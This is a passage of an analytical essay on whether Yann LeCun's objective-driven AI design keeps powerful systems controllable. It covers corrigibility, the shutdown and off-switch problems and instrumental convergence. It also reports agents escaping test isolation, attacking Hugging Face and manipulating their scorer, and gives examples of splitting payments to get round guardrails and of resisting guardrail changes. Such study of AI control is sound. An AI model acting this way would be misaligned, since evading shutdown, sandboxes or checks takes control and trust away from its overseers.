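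Tian and colleagues found a partial repair. They trained a small network to infer from the predicted states which actions would have produced them, and the planner penalized plans whose actions differed from the inferred ones. Success on the door task rose from 39% to 76%, with at most 3.1% more planning time across the main tests. Such a large improvement for so little effort suggests that some of the problem comes from immature engineering. But almost a quarter of the plans still failed, and the new check is itself a learned network that a more powerful search might exploit, just as attackers have found ways around many detectors of adversarial images.

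Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, looked more closely at how much search is too much, using a three-level planner of the kind LeCun proposed to guide a simulated ant-like robot through a maze. Ten steps of optimisation reduced the real distance from the goal, measured in the model's representation, from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps the real distance was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

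The same world model was better at judging plans that nobody had optimised against it. It picked the best of eight plans 27% of the time when the plans were recorded from real behaviour and 12% of the time when they came from a long search, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to propose plausible plans and used the world model only to choose among them. With 100 proposals and no further optimisation, the real distance fell to 20.2, lower than after any amount of the original search. The share of intermediate goals inside walls also fell, from 2.31% to 0.31%.

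These results strongly support limiting search, but they also complicate LeCun's account of why planning is safer than fine-tuning. A planner that chooses only among familiar proposals relies on a trained network to suggest what to do, much as a language model does. It still checks each proposal against the guardrails, which is a real advantage, but it loses some of its ability to find new solutions in unusual situations.

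Other remedies try to improve the model where the planner uses it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) recommends training on the planner's own trajectories, so that the model learns what actually happens when they are followed. This is a sensible way to prevent accidents that a simulator can reproduce, but nobody can collect real examples of permanent loss of human control. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates the model after each action the robot takes. This corrects errors only after they occur, and it could change the representation that a fixed guardrail relies on. *Stuck in Place* (2026) lists shorter predictions among the standard countermeasures, but these cannot reveal harm that occurs after the prediction ends.

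All these experiments counted failures to reach a goal, and none measured how often a planner broke a guardrail. Planning may put less pressure on a hard guardrail than on a goal, because the guardrail only has to be met, except on tasks where every safe plan scores poorly on the goal.

### Safety filters

Control engineers have methods that can turn a check into a proof, provided they know how the machine behaves. One is the control barrier function. Engineers choose a function h(s) that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. For the knife, h could be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.3 metres. A filter then allows an action only if the next state satisfies

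h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(sₜ)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the blade is 80 centimetres away, so h is 0.5. After the next step, h must be at least 0.4, which means a distance of at least 70 centimetres. The step after that must leave at least 62. The blade can keep approaching more and more slowly, but h never drops below zero, so the blade never crosses the 30-centimetre limit. If the planner proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

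The proof covers the whole future, unlike a planner that looks only T steps ahead. But the proof requires that a permitted action always exists. The robot might be moving the blade towards someone at 1 metre per second from 50 centimetres away. If it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 centimetres to stop, so the blade will end up only 25 centimetres from the person. The blade is still outside the limit when braking starts, but the robot can no longer keep it from crossing.

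Reachability analysis finds such states by working backwards from the danger. Let ℓ(s) be the present margin of safety and f(s, a) the state that follows action a. Engineers calculate

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

which is the smallest margin that would ever occur if the machine did its best from now on. In the example, ℓ is 20 centimetres but V is minus 5. A filter built on V lets the planner do as it likes while V stays positive, and takes over before it reaches zero. To allow for other people's movements, engineers can assume the worst movement at each step.

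An exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Six variables with 100 values each already give a trillion states, and V-JEPA 2 uses about 360,000 numbers to represent a single image. Researchers who want filters for learned representations therefore train one network to recognise failures from labelled examples and another to estimate V. This lets them cover hazards that have no simple formula. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pouring coffee too fast.

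The filter's safety proof then no longer holds, because both networks can be wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that methods based on learned world models cannot guarantee physical safety and become much less reliable when conditions change. Real data also contain very few catastrophic failures, so a network has little chance to learn to recognize them. Traditional filters can prevent a collision, but they need a sufficiently accurate model of the machine and a definition of danger in advance, and they cannot tell when the context makes it dangerous to hand someone a knife. For this reason, Kim and colleagues recommend several independent safety modules, including one that can block physical actions whatever the main system proposes. LeCun could adopt that arrangement without changing much else in his design.

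### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors proposed a research programme called guaranteed safe AI, which would extend this style of reasoning to AI in general. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof could be of a probability, such as a chance of violation below one in a million.

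LeCun's design already has counterparts to the world model and the specification, but it has no verifier, and its world model is not precise enough for one to use. The verifier could examine each plan separately and block any that lacks a proof, so it would not have to analyse the billions of numbers inside a neural network. An untrusted system could even write the proofs, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

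A correct verifier never accepts a false proof, so a planner could not get an unsafe plan past the check merely by searching for longer. But we may learn nothing useful about the world from a valid proof about an inaccurate model. Suppose the proof limits the chance of a violation to one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall risk could then be as high as about 1%, and proving a lower limit would hardly reduce it.

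Writing accurate formal models is hard even for simple situations. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to write formal models of nine games with known rules. Of the 135 results, 134 ran correctly, but only 28 of those exactly matched the structure of the reference model. The test was somewhat harsh, because a model can differ from the reference by describing the same game in more detail. The researchers also turned off the language models' reasoning and counted only first attempts. Better tools will surely improve the figures, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model is accurate because it runs.

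Many real situations have no reference to compare a model with. In one of Djaffal and colleagues' scenarios, a robot arranges seats for a company dinner in Riyadh. The company wants men and women to sit together, but a staff member privately tells the robot that the venue prefers to separate them. Two language models turned this description into formal models with different structures. A verifier could check a seating plan against either formal model, but could not determine which one described the situation properly.

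Supporters of the programme have a good reply to part of this objection. A world model doesn't need to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it includes every possibility that matters. A robot can keep a blade away from someone without knowing where they will walk if it assumes they might move in any direction at up to, say, 2 metres per second. A proof based on that assumption holds for every movement at or below that speed, including ones nobody foresaw.

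This approach works well when physics limits what can happen, but it is much less useful when the danger depends on how people respond to information. If a system sends a million people a message or publishes a design for a new molecule, a cautious model has to allow for almost any reaction, including disastrous ones, so the verifier would reject nearly everything. To let useful plans through, the builders would have to assume that certain reactions will not happen, and the proof would be only as reliable as those assumptions.

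Open environments also contain people who want the system to fail. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, describe how attackers could corrupt a system's training data, sensors or memory so that a dangerous action appears safe, which they call a "predictive safety illusion". A proof that starts from a false picture of the present offers no protection against this, and operators may watch a system less carefully once it has a safety certificate. Engineers can reduce the risk in a factory by fencing off the machine and controlling what reaches its sensors, but they cannot do the same for a system whose job is to read messages from strangers and act on them.

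## Would a system more capable than its makers keep its guardrails?

A capable system, like an attacker, could have reasons to get around the limits its makers set. LeCun doubts that it would, unless someone built those reasons in. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it in pursuit of a goal, and that it does not supply the goal. Animals try to survive because natural selection hardwired that goal into them. Intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do", they wrote, but people tend to link the two because intelligence helped individuals dominate others among our primate ancestors. In their view, machines will have only the drives that people give them, because machines never went through natural selection.

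Zador and LeCun give the example of Asian elephants, whose females live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Nobody would attribute that difference to intelligence.

The elephants show that a clever creature need not want to rule, but not that evolution is the only thing that can make a creature or a machine protect itself. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on AI and natural selection, reports that optimists think the analogy between AI and humans breaks down over self-protection. Their critics reply that planning can produce the same behaviour without any instinct. According to this thesis, called instrumental convergence, very different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay running, gain resources and resist changes to its goals. An AI trying to cure a disease and one trying to make money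 on the stock market will both do better if nobody turns them off.

### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an argument among several well-known researchers in the comments on LeCun's Facebook post sharing the article. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described a toy problem in which a robot gets its only reward from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Any chance that the person will act, however small, makes pressing the button part of the best way to fetch the coffee. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and he is right about the toy problem as long as pressing the button has no downside for the robot.

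Zador objected that real robots would risk retaliation, so killing people would rarely be the best plan. He added that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation could protect itself in other ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's objection is a reason to think violence is less likely, but it doesn't reduce the risk of people losing control.

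LeCun's main answer was that nobody would build such a robot. He wrote that it would be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and compared it to building cars without brakes. He added that once the robot has delivered the coffee, staying on no longer serves its objective.

A short calculation shows when a safeguard term is enough. Let L be the cost to the robot of failing at its task, q the probability that someone will switch it off first, and e the cost in effort and risk of disabling the switch. A guardrail adds a further cost g for disabling it. The robot leaves the switch alone if

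q × L < e + g

Suppose a robot loses 1 point if it fails to bring the coffee, faces a 10% chance of being switched off, and loses 0.01 points by disabling the switch. Without a guardrail, it disables the switch, because 0.01 is less than the expected loss of 0.1 from leaving the switch working. A guardrail penalty, g, of 5 easily prevents this, so LeCun is right about coffee. But if the same robot is running a research project whose failure would lose it 1,000 points, the expected loss rises to 100 and a penalty of 5 is far too small. Builders would have to raise the penalty or use a hard constraint, which works like an infinite g.

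Even an infinite g has no effect on actions that the guardrail doesn't cover. The robot might start work only when its owner has gone out, or reassure the owner that everything is fine. If that lowers its utility by 0.02 and the guardrail doesn't count it as interference, the robot will do it, because avoiding the switch is still worth 0.1. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, objected to penalty terms for this reason. If a toaster design burns the bread, they wrote, the answer is not to add a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil.

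The formula also explains why small jobs are fairly safe. If every way around the guardrail takes more than 0.1 in time and effort, the robot will just make the coffee. But as systems become more capable, people will give them more important jobs, which raises L. The systems will also find more ways to avoid interruption and carry them out with less time and effort, which lowers e. Zador's threat of retaliation is also part of e, but it deters only a system that expects to lose.

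LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives, since otherwise animals like orangutans would try to dominate others. This may be true of animals, which do not plan far ahead. But a planner that minimises a cost has no separate, weaker motivation for subgoals. It values avoiding the switch at exactly q × L, the cost it expects to save by doing so.

Late in the exchange, LeCun told Russell that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained the systems in advance to meet an objective, and the systems then ran without using it, so they had "no way to spontaneously deviate from the original behavior". He said that nobody had a good design for a machine that was driven by an objective and could invent new ways to achieve it in the real world, but three years later he published a design for one, which he called objective-driven AI.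 Russell's argument is about machines that optimise a fixed, known objective when they act, so it applies more directly to objective-driven AI than to the systems LeCun was defending in 2019.

### Hunger, pain and curiosity

According to a magazine article that LeCun quoted in the 2019 exchange, he had told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. His 2022 paper suggests machine versions of hunger and pain, along with curiosity, as parts of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes argued that each of the three would give a system a reason to seek control:

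- A system that feels hunger when its battery is low has a reason to make sure that people can't refuse to recharge it. It could charm them into agreeing, or get itself into a position where it doesn't have to ask.
- A system that avoids pain has a reason to take power away from anyone who might hurt it or fail to protect it.
- A curious system has a reason to escape from people who might not give it enough interesting things to do.

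Leaving these drives out might not solve the problem. Byrnes thinks a system might not learn well enough without curiosity. He also points out that useful goals have the same effect, since a system trying to design a better solar cell will do worse if someone turns it off.

Another reply is that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, yet many are pleasant colleagues. Byrnes answers that people also value kindness, friendship and following norms for their own sake. A sociopath who is treated well may cooperate as long as it benefits them and then stop. Treating an AI well therefore can't replace building kindness into it, and nobody yet knows how to build kindness in.

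Two other details of LeCun's 2022 paper make the problem worse. One suggested drive rewards the system for "taking actions that have an observable impact", so that it explores and learns more. This comes close to rewarding influence for its own sake. LeCun also writes that the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise the intrinsic cost "over the long run". A coffee errand ends, as he told Russell, but a battery always needs charging again, so a system with these drives always has a reason to stay on.

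In his later lectures he talks much less about drives and more about tasks and guardrails. That is an improvement, because a system with a finite task, a short planning horizon and no drives of its own would have little reason to resist anyone. But a machine that does research or runs an organisation for years would still be pursuing a goal, which someone could interrupt.

### Immutability and correction

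The intrinsic cost in LeCun's 2022 design is immutable, but in 2019 he had insisted that objectives "must be updatable" because nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives. He proposed to Russell that they might agree on this. He thought machines would be easier to correct than people, because engineers can modify a machine's firmware. Russell replied with an example that LeCun himself had supplied, in which Facebook set its software to maximise clicks and later had to stop. The example shows that competent people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system, though in this case the software did nothing to prevent the change.

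A more capable system might try to stop its engineers from changing its guardrails. Suppose that engineers want to increase the knife robot's safety distance from 30 centimetres to 50. The robot scores every predicted future with its present cost function. Under that function, a future with the new limit looks worse, because the robot takes longer over its errands and gains nothing that the function counts. A plan that prevents the change therefore gets a better score. This matters for a system that plans over months and understands what its engineers are doing, but not for a robot that plans a few seconds ahead, because next week's update never appears in its predictions.

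Making the cost immutable protects it from the system's own learning, but it also gives the system a reason to protect the cost from its makers. Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" for a system without this problem. A corrigible system lets its makers change it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure that any new systems it creates are corrigible too. This matters especially for guardrails because, according to Holtman (2019), any moral or legal constraints that people write into a machine will probably have loopholes at first.

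In the Facebook exchange, LeCun suggested that if AI ever became clever enough to foil people's attempts to set its objectives, people could build equally powerful AI to set them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another, the discriminator, judges them. Yoshua Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training the first network against a *fixed* judge doesn't work because the network ends up repeating the same output. In the image systems, the judge has to keep learning along with the network it judges, which a hardwired guardrail can't do unless people can update it.

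### Why a shutdown button is hard to add

Soares and colleagues proved that the obvious way to make a machine correctable, rewarding it for shutting down when someone presses a button, causes trouble if the reward is too small or too large. In this example, unlike the earlier ones, higher scores are better. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it finishes its work undisturbed, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort takes 1 point off its score.

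| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent gets no reward when the button is pressed, it does best by keeping people away from the button. With a reward of 20, it does best by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving so badly that they have to. It leaves the button alone only when the reward roughly matches the value of carrying on. But that value changes all the time. If the agent's work suddenly goes very well, a reward that used to be right becomes too small.

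Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. In their model, this works for the button itself. The agent shuts down when told to, and it won't give up any reward to make a press more or less likely.

The agent won't make any effort to keep the button working either. In one example, an agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery stop when someone presses the button takes even slightly more effort, the agent leaves that feature out. The adjustment compensates the agent for whatever would go wrong during a shutdown, so it has no reason to include the feature.

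The method also encourages wishful thinking. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The method sets the agent's expected score equal to its score in the cases where nobody presses the button, so the agent expects 10. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix this, but that the problem with new machinery would be harder to fix. They concluded that nobody had a satisfactory solution.

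Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, has since described the shutdown problem as mainly an engineering problem. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) suggests giving an AI a single final goal of being shut down. This would suit LeCun's architecture, because builders could hardwire the goal and would have less need to change it later. A system with that goal would also have no use for power that helps it only if it keeps running. The bottom row of the table shows the danger of making shutdown too attractive, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that builders can overcome it.

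### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tested whether an AI would resist being switched off if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself. They cited a 2015 Business Insider interview with LeCun, *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, for the view that it would not.

In the game, a robot is trying to do what is best for a human, but it may be unsure whether a particular action is good. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off.

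Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth minus 10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits for a human who always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, which gives an expected value of 6. The robot is better off waiting because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

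Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, and the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth only 9, so the robot bypasses the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with no doubt about its objective will defer only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar result in a version where the human first communicates a preference to the robot. If the human is not fully rational, the robot can leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

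With equal gains and losses, as in this example, the condition is simple. If p is the robot's confidence that the action is good, and ε is the human's error rate, the robot waits when

p < 1 − ε

The robot defers as long as it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. If the human errs 10% of the time, a robot that is 85% confident will wait and one that is 95% confident will not. This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But a system more capable than its makers will often be confident enough not to defer to them, and sometimes it will be wrong.

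Objective-driven AI with a hardwired cost is close to the case of the robot that is certain of its objective. Its cost function defines what it is trying to achieve, so it has no reason to treat someone reaching for the off switch as evidence that the function is mistaken. LeCun could change this and still keep a fixed cost. Builders could hardwire an instruction to find out what people want, and let the system learn the answer from what people do, including when they switch it off. In the Facebook exchange, Bengio said he liked Russell's version of this idea.

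Making a robot uncertain about what people want has two drawbacks. The uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. The robot's instructions can also be wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine whose makers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. The machine would not know whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

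### Parts the fixed cost does not control

Much of LeCun's system, including the critic, lies outside the hardwired intrinsic cost. The planner minimises the sum of this cost and a trainable cost, which the critic supplies. The critic predicts future intrinsic cost and also represents the system's current subgoals. LeCun suggests that it could learn some of these by watching experts and inferring their goals. Unless the guardrail is a hard constraint, an attractive enough subgoal could outweigh it.

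The fast policy, which acts without consulting the cost, can pick up bad habits from the planner. Suppose the planner has learned that its work goes better when it schedules risky steps for times when no supervisor is watching. A policy trained to imitate its choices would do the same, but without any calculation about supervisors that a guardrail could detect. If engineers changed the guardrail, the habit could remain in the policy until they retrained it.

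Instrumental convergence would be most likely to appear in the configurator, which chooses the subgoals. Getting more computing power, money or access is a natural early step in many large tasks, so a configurator that learned from experience which subgoals lead to success would probably choose such steps often. Guardrails could still reject individual plans. But if they check only one plan at a time, they could miss the combined effect of a series of purchases, accounts and permissions that each look harmless.

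A system built by an AI might not contain the AI's guardrails. If an objective-driven system writes control software for a factory, the guardrails stay in its own cost function, and the software that runs the factory may have none. The builders would need a guardrail that covers the effects of the new software for as long as it runs, or a rule that anything the system builds must have equivalent guardrails. The building-site example shows why they can't take this for granted. Telling a system to preserve its shutdown behavior no matter what isn't enough either, because, as Soares and colleagues point out, it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

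Engineers can address all of these gaps by requiring the planner to check the policy's actions when there is time, limiting the subgoals the configurator may choose, and reviewing any software before it runs. These precautions are sensible, but engineers have to add them, and each depends on people or programs that can judge the work of a more capable system.

### Could a learned part develop its own aims?

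Some researchers worry that a trained network could come to contain a planner, called a mesa-optimiser, with a goal that nobody gave it. In LeCun's system, the world model might contain a hidden planner that distorts the model's predictions so that the system chooses actions that serve the planner's goal. The hardwired cost function would be intact, but it would be scoring false predictions.

In the comments on his essay, Byrnes said he thought this was "quite unlikely" in systems of this kind and that builders could do a lot to prevent it, though he cautioned that it depends on the details of how the system works. He sees an advantage in the architecture because engineers know which part of memory holds the world model, which holds the critic, and how each part learns. A network trained only to predict the next state gets no direct benefit from pursuing a goal in the outside world.

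Another commenter accepted that some versions of the worry are unlikely but thought that labels such as "critic" and "world model" could falsely reassure people. Whatever they are called, the actor and the critic would probably need some knowledge of the world and some ability to plan to do their jobs. If training did not fully work, the actor might also learn to pursue something other than a good score from the critic, even without a hidden agent.

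Byrnes is probably right about the world model, especially if engineers freeze it after training. The configurator is harder to judge because LeCun has not said how it would learn. A component that chooses subgoals and learns from success is also much closer to an agent than one that predicts video. Byrnes mainly worries about a failure he expects even if no part has secret aims, in which the planner, critic and world model work normally and produce a plan that kills people, because the cost function gave it a good score.

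## Would the first very capable systems be built this way?

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 do not have LeCun's guardrails, so those guardrails cannot protect people from them. These systems are language-model agents, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The leading laboratories also use them to speed up AI research. Developers steer them mostly by fine-tuning, and also use permissions, monitoring and sealed-off test environments.

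AMI Labs is at a much earlier stage. In March 2026 it announced that it had raised about $1 billion. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May showed current world models to be brittle. In September Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice president for world models, told a conference panel that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI Labs promises open publications and open source, but for now outsiders can't easily judge how far its work on guardrails has progressed.

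LeCun does not expect to overtake language models quickly. In May 2026 he promised demonstrations in robotics, industrial process control and healthcare within 12 to 18 months, according to Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a summary of a podcast interview. In April he had repeated at Brown University that in five years researchers would "at the very best" be on a good path towards human intelligence, but would not have reached it. If AI that matches people at most intellectual work arrives before 2031, his forecast will have been wrong, either because his objective-driven AI developed much faster than he thought possible or because another design got there first.

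If very capable systems arrived soon, they would probably be built on language models, because that is where most of the money has gone. LeCun complained at Brown that "hundreds of billions" had gone into an industry that counts on language models to reach human-level intelligence. If the total is $200 billion, AMI Labs has raised about 0.5% as much. In Davos in January, he criticized the industry as "completely LLM-pilled", as Fortune (2026) reported.

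### "A recipe for disaster"

LeCun thinks these agents are dangerous. In a January 2026 interview with John Werner in Davos, he called agentic systems based on language models "a recipe for disaster", according to an online summary that quotes him. People also attribute to him the claim that language models are "intrinsically unsafe". That phrase comes from a podcast of 15 May, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). It is the title of a chapter that begins about 44 minutes in, and the episode's description lists it among his beliefs. The programme may have chosen the wording, but LeCun does make the argument. According to Video Highlight's summary, he doubts that anyone can ever make these models reliable, because they cannot accurately predict the consequences of their actions. At Brown he said that acting without such predictions is "a very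 bad way to produce an action" and "might be dangerous".

He overstates this a little. Language models can describe many consequences of an action in words, and several of the predictive guardrails that researchers have tested depend on this ability. But he is right that an ordinary agent has no fixed mechanism that makes it consult a prediction and act on the result. Objective-driven AI would be an improvement in this respect.

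LeCun's safety claim doesn't cover very capable AI that arrives soon as an extension of today's agents. He also says that systems of this type are unsafe and that their makers can't fix them, which makes his lack of concern even harder to justify. Someone who believed everything he says about design would have more reason to fear early arrival by this route than someone who thought fine-tuning worked well.

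### Can language models become that capable?

He would probably reply that they can't. In Davos he said that language models have succeeded "because language is easy". He said they pass the bar exam and write code, but nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. In Paris in July he called them "completely useless" for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings, according to French Tech Journal. His favourite comparison is with children. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He also said in Davos that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice, while self-driving systems have trained on millions of hours of data.

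These are reasonable arguments about how efficiently machines learn physical skills, and he may be right that language models will never match people at everything. But this is a forecast about capability, not control. If it is correct, language models will be too weak to cause a catastrophe whether or not anyone can control them, and if it is wrong, very capable systems will exist without his guardrails. Low concern about language models therefore depends on a prediction of what they won't be able to do, and controllable design was supposed to make such predictions unnecessary.

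The prediction would also have to cover more than his usual examples, which concern bodies, roads and household chores. Weakness at physical tasks would make some catastrophes harder to cause, but an agent that can't load a dishwasher might still break into computers and hire people to do the physical tasks it can't.

Language models could also help people build very capable AI of a different kind. Much of AI research is mathematics and software, the two fields that LeCun exempted in Seoul from his verdict on current AI. According to Video Highlight, he thinks the models solve problems well but lack the creativity to form new concepts or plan a program's architecture. If so, people would still have to supply the main ideas, while agents wrote the code and ran the experiments. That could be enough to speed up the development of a new architecture, perhaps LeCun's own. If it were his, developers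 would have objective-driven AI sooner than he expects, but agents he distrusts would have written much of its code. Developers would need to check that code carefully, especially the guardrails.

### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation during a test found a way to communicate, and several hundred of them took part in hacking Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made a similar complaint that week.

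The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI. They report that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. The agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automated scorer worked. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so some details may be wrong.

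The isolation failed on both readings, but they differ on what the agents had been "asked" to do. An agent that knows an attack is outside its task is not doing exactly what its instructions say. LeCun's description fits better if the real request was to get a high score and the agents pursued it by whatever means they could find. But then the incident is a case of software taking an objective literally and reaching it in a way that nobody wanted. If anything, that makes it more relevant to LeCun's own design, because critics such as Russell and Byrnes expect the same failure from a machine that minimises a fixed cost function.

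According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the agents kept coordinating even after finding the answers to the test, and turned to manipulating the system that would score them. Cotra called securing test environments, on its own, a "losing battle". She said the agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motivations stay the same, will search hard for weaknesses.

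This argument supports LeCun's architecture better than his own comments on the incident do. An agent in a sandbox may still look for a way out. A hard constraint inside the planner would make the system reject any plan in which it leaves the test, so it would not try to exploit a flaw in the sandbox. Builders could write one version of this rule by listing the computers that the system may connect to, but the planner would still have to recognise indirect ways of reaching other computers. Even so, this is the kind of safety problem for which explicit guardrails look most promising.

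### A language model inside a planner

Developers could try to get this benefit without giving up language models. LeCun's own plans add a language interface to a system that reasons by other means. The language model would turn a user's request into a task objective, and a planner would work out how to achieve it. A more ambitious combination would let the language model propose whole plans, while a world model predicted their results and fixed code rejected any that broke a constraint.

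Simpler versions of this second arrangement already exist in systems that pick the best of a language model's many candidate answers. Game-playing programs similarly use one network to suggest moves and another to judge them. LeCun and Manyika also discuss an easier case, in which the output is a computer program or mathematical proof that the system can run or check without a human rating. A safety constraint is most reliable when it can be checked this directly.

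Suppose a company asks such a system to buy $480,000 worth of laptops, and a guardrail forbids any payment above $50,000 without a manager's approval. The language model suggests twelve orders of $40,000. Each payment satisfies the rule, so the planner accepts the plan, although the manager would have wanted to see it. A limit on total monthly spending would close this gap. But the language model was trained on text describing many ways to get around rules, so it may find other gaps that a random search would miss.

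Training could make this problem worse. Developers would want the language model to propose fewer plans that fail the check, and the easy way to achieve that is to reward it for plans that pass. The model would then learn both to avoid dangerous plans and to write dangerous plans that look acceptable. Keeping the results of the check out of the training data would remove this pressure but make the system slower.

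Another difficulty is that office work needs a different world model from the ones AMI Labs is developing. A model trained on video and industrial sensor data may predict how a turbine will behave, but it has no obvious way to predict what will happen if the system emails a supplier or changes someone's access to a database. For now, the most practical way to predict these outcomes is to use another language model. The guardrail would then depend on the technology that LeCun calls unreliable, and such guardrails have had mixed results in experiments.

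Even so, mixed systems are the most likely way for LeCun's ideas to affect AI that arrives in the next few years, because developers can add a planner's checks to agents they already have. The protection would be strongest for limits that ordinary code can measure and enforce, such as spending and network access. For everything else, a mixed system would be safer than an unprotected agent, perhaps much safer, but not safe by construction.

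### Would builders keep the guardrails?

Even if the design worked perfectly, developers would still have to choose to use it. LeCun accepts that their choices matter. The Decoder reports his view that machines will one day have a form of morality, but that its alignment will depend on how humans define the machines' goals and guardrails.

Many builders would have good commercial reasons to install guardrails. The owner of a chemical plant doesn't want an explosion, and AMI Labs is aiming at such customers. LeCun's comparison with cars applies here, since few people would buy a car without brakes. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Guardrails also make a system slower or more expensive, because they rule out the plan with the lowest task cost whenever that plan is dangerous. In the earlier kitchen example, waiting for the person to move had three times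 the task cost of carrying the knife past them. A company whose system never waits could undercut its rivals for years before anything went badly wrong.

The number of developers matters too. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of keeping adequate guardrails, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one fails to is about 40%. With fifty developers it is 92%. The risk could be much lower if a law applied to all of them, or higher if they were racing and copied each other's shortcuts.

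The two guardrails that LeCun considers essential, submission to humans and empathy, can conflict when someone tries to misuse a machine. A perfectly submissive machine wouldn't take control for itself, but it would obey a criminal or a dictator, so empathy would have to override submission in such cases. But if the machine refuses any order it judges to be harmful, people might be unable to correct it when its judgement is bad. Builders could require it to obey only certain people, such as judges or regulators, but they would have to choose those people and protect the system against impostors.

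### Guardrails that anyone can delete

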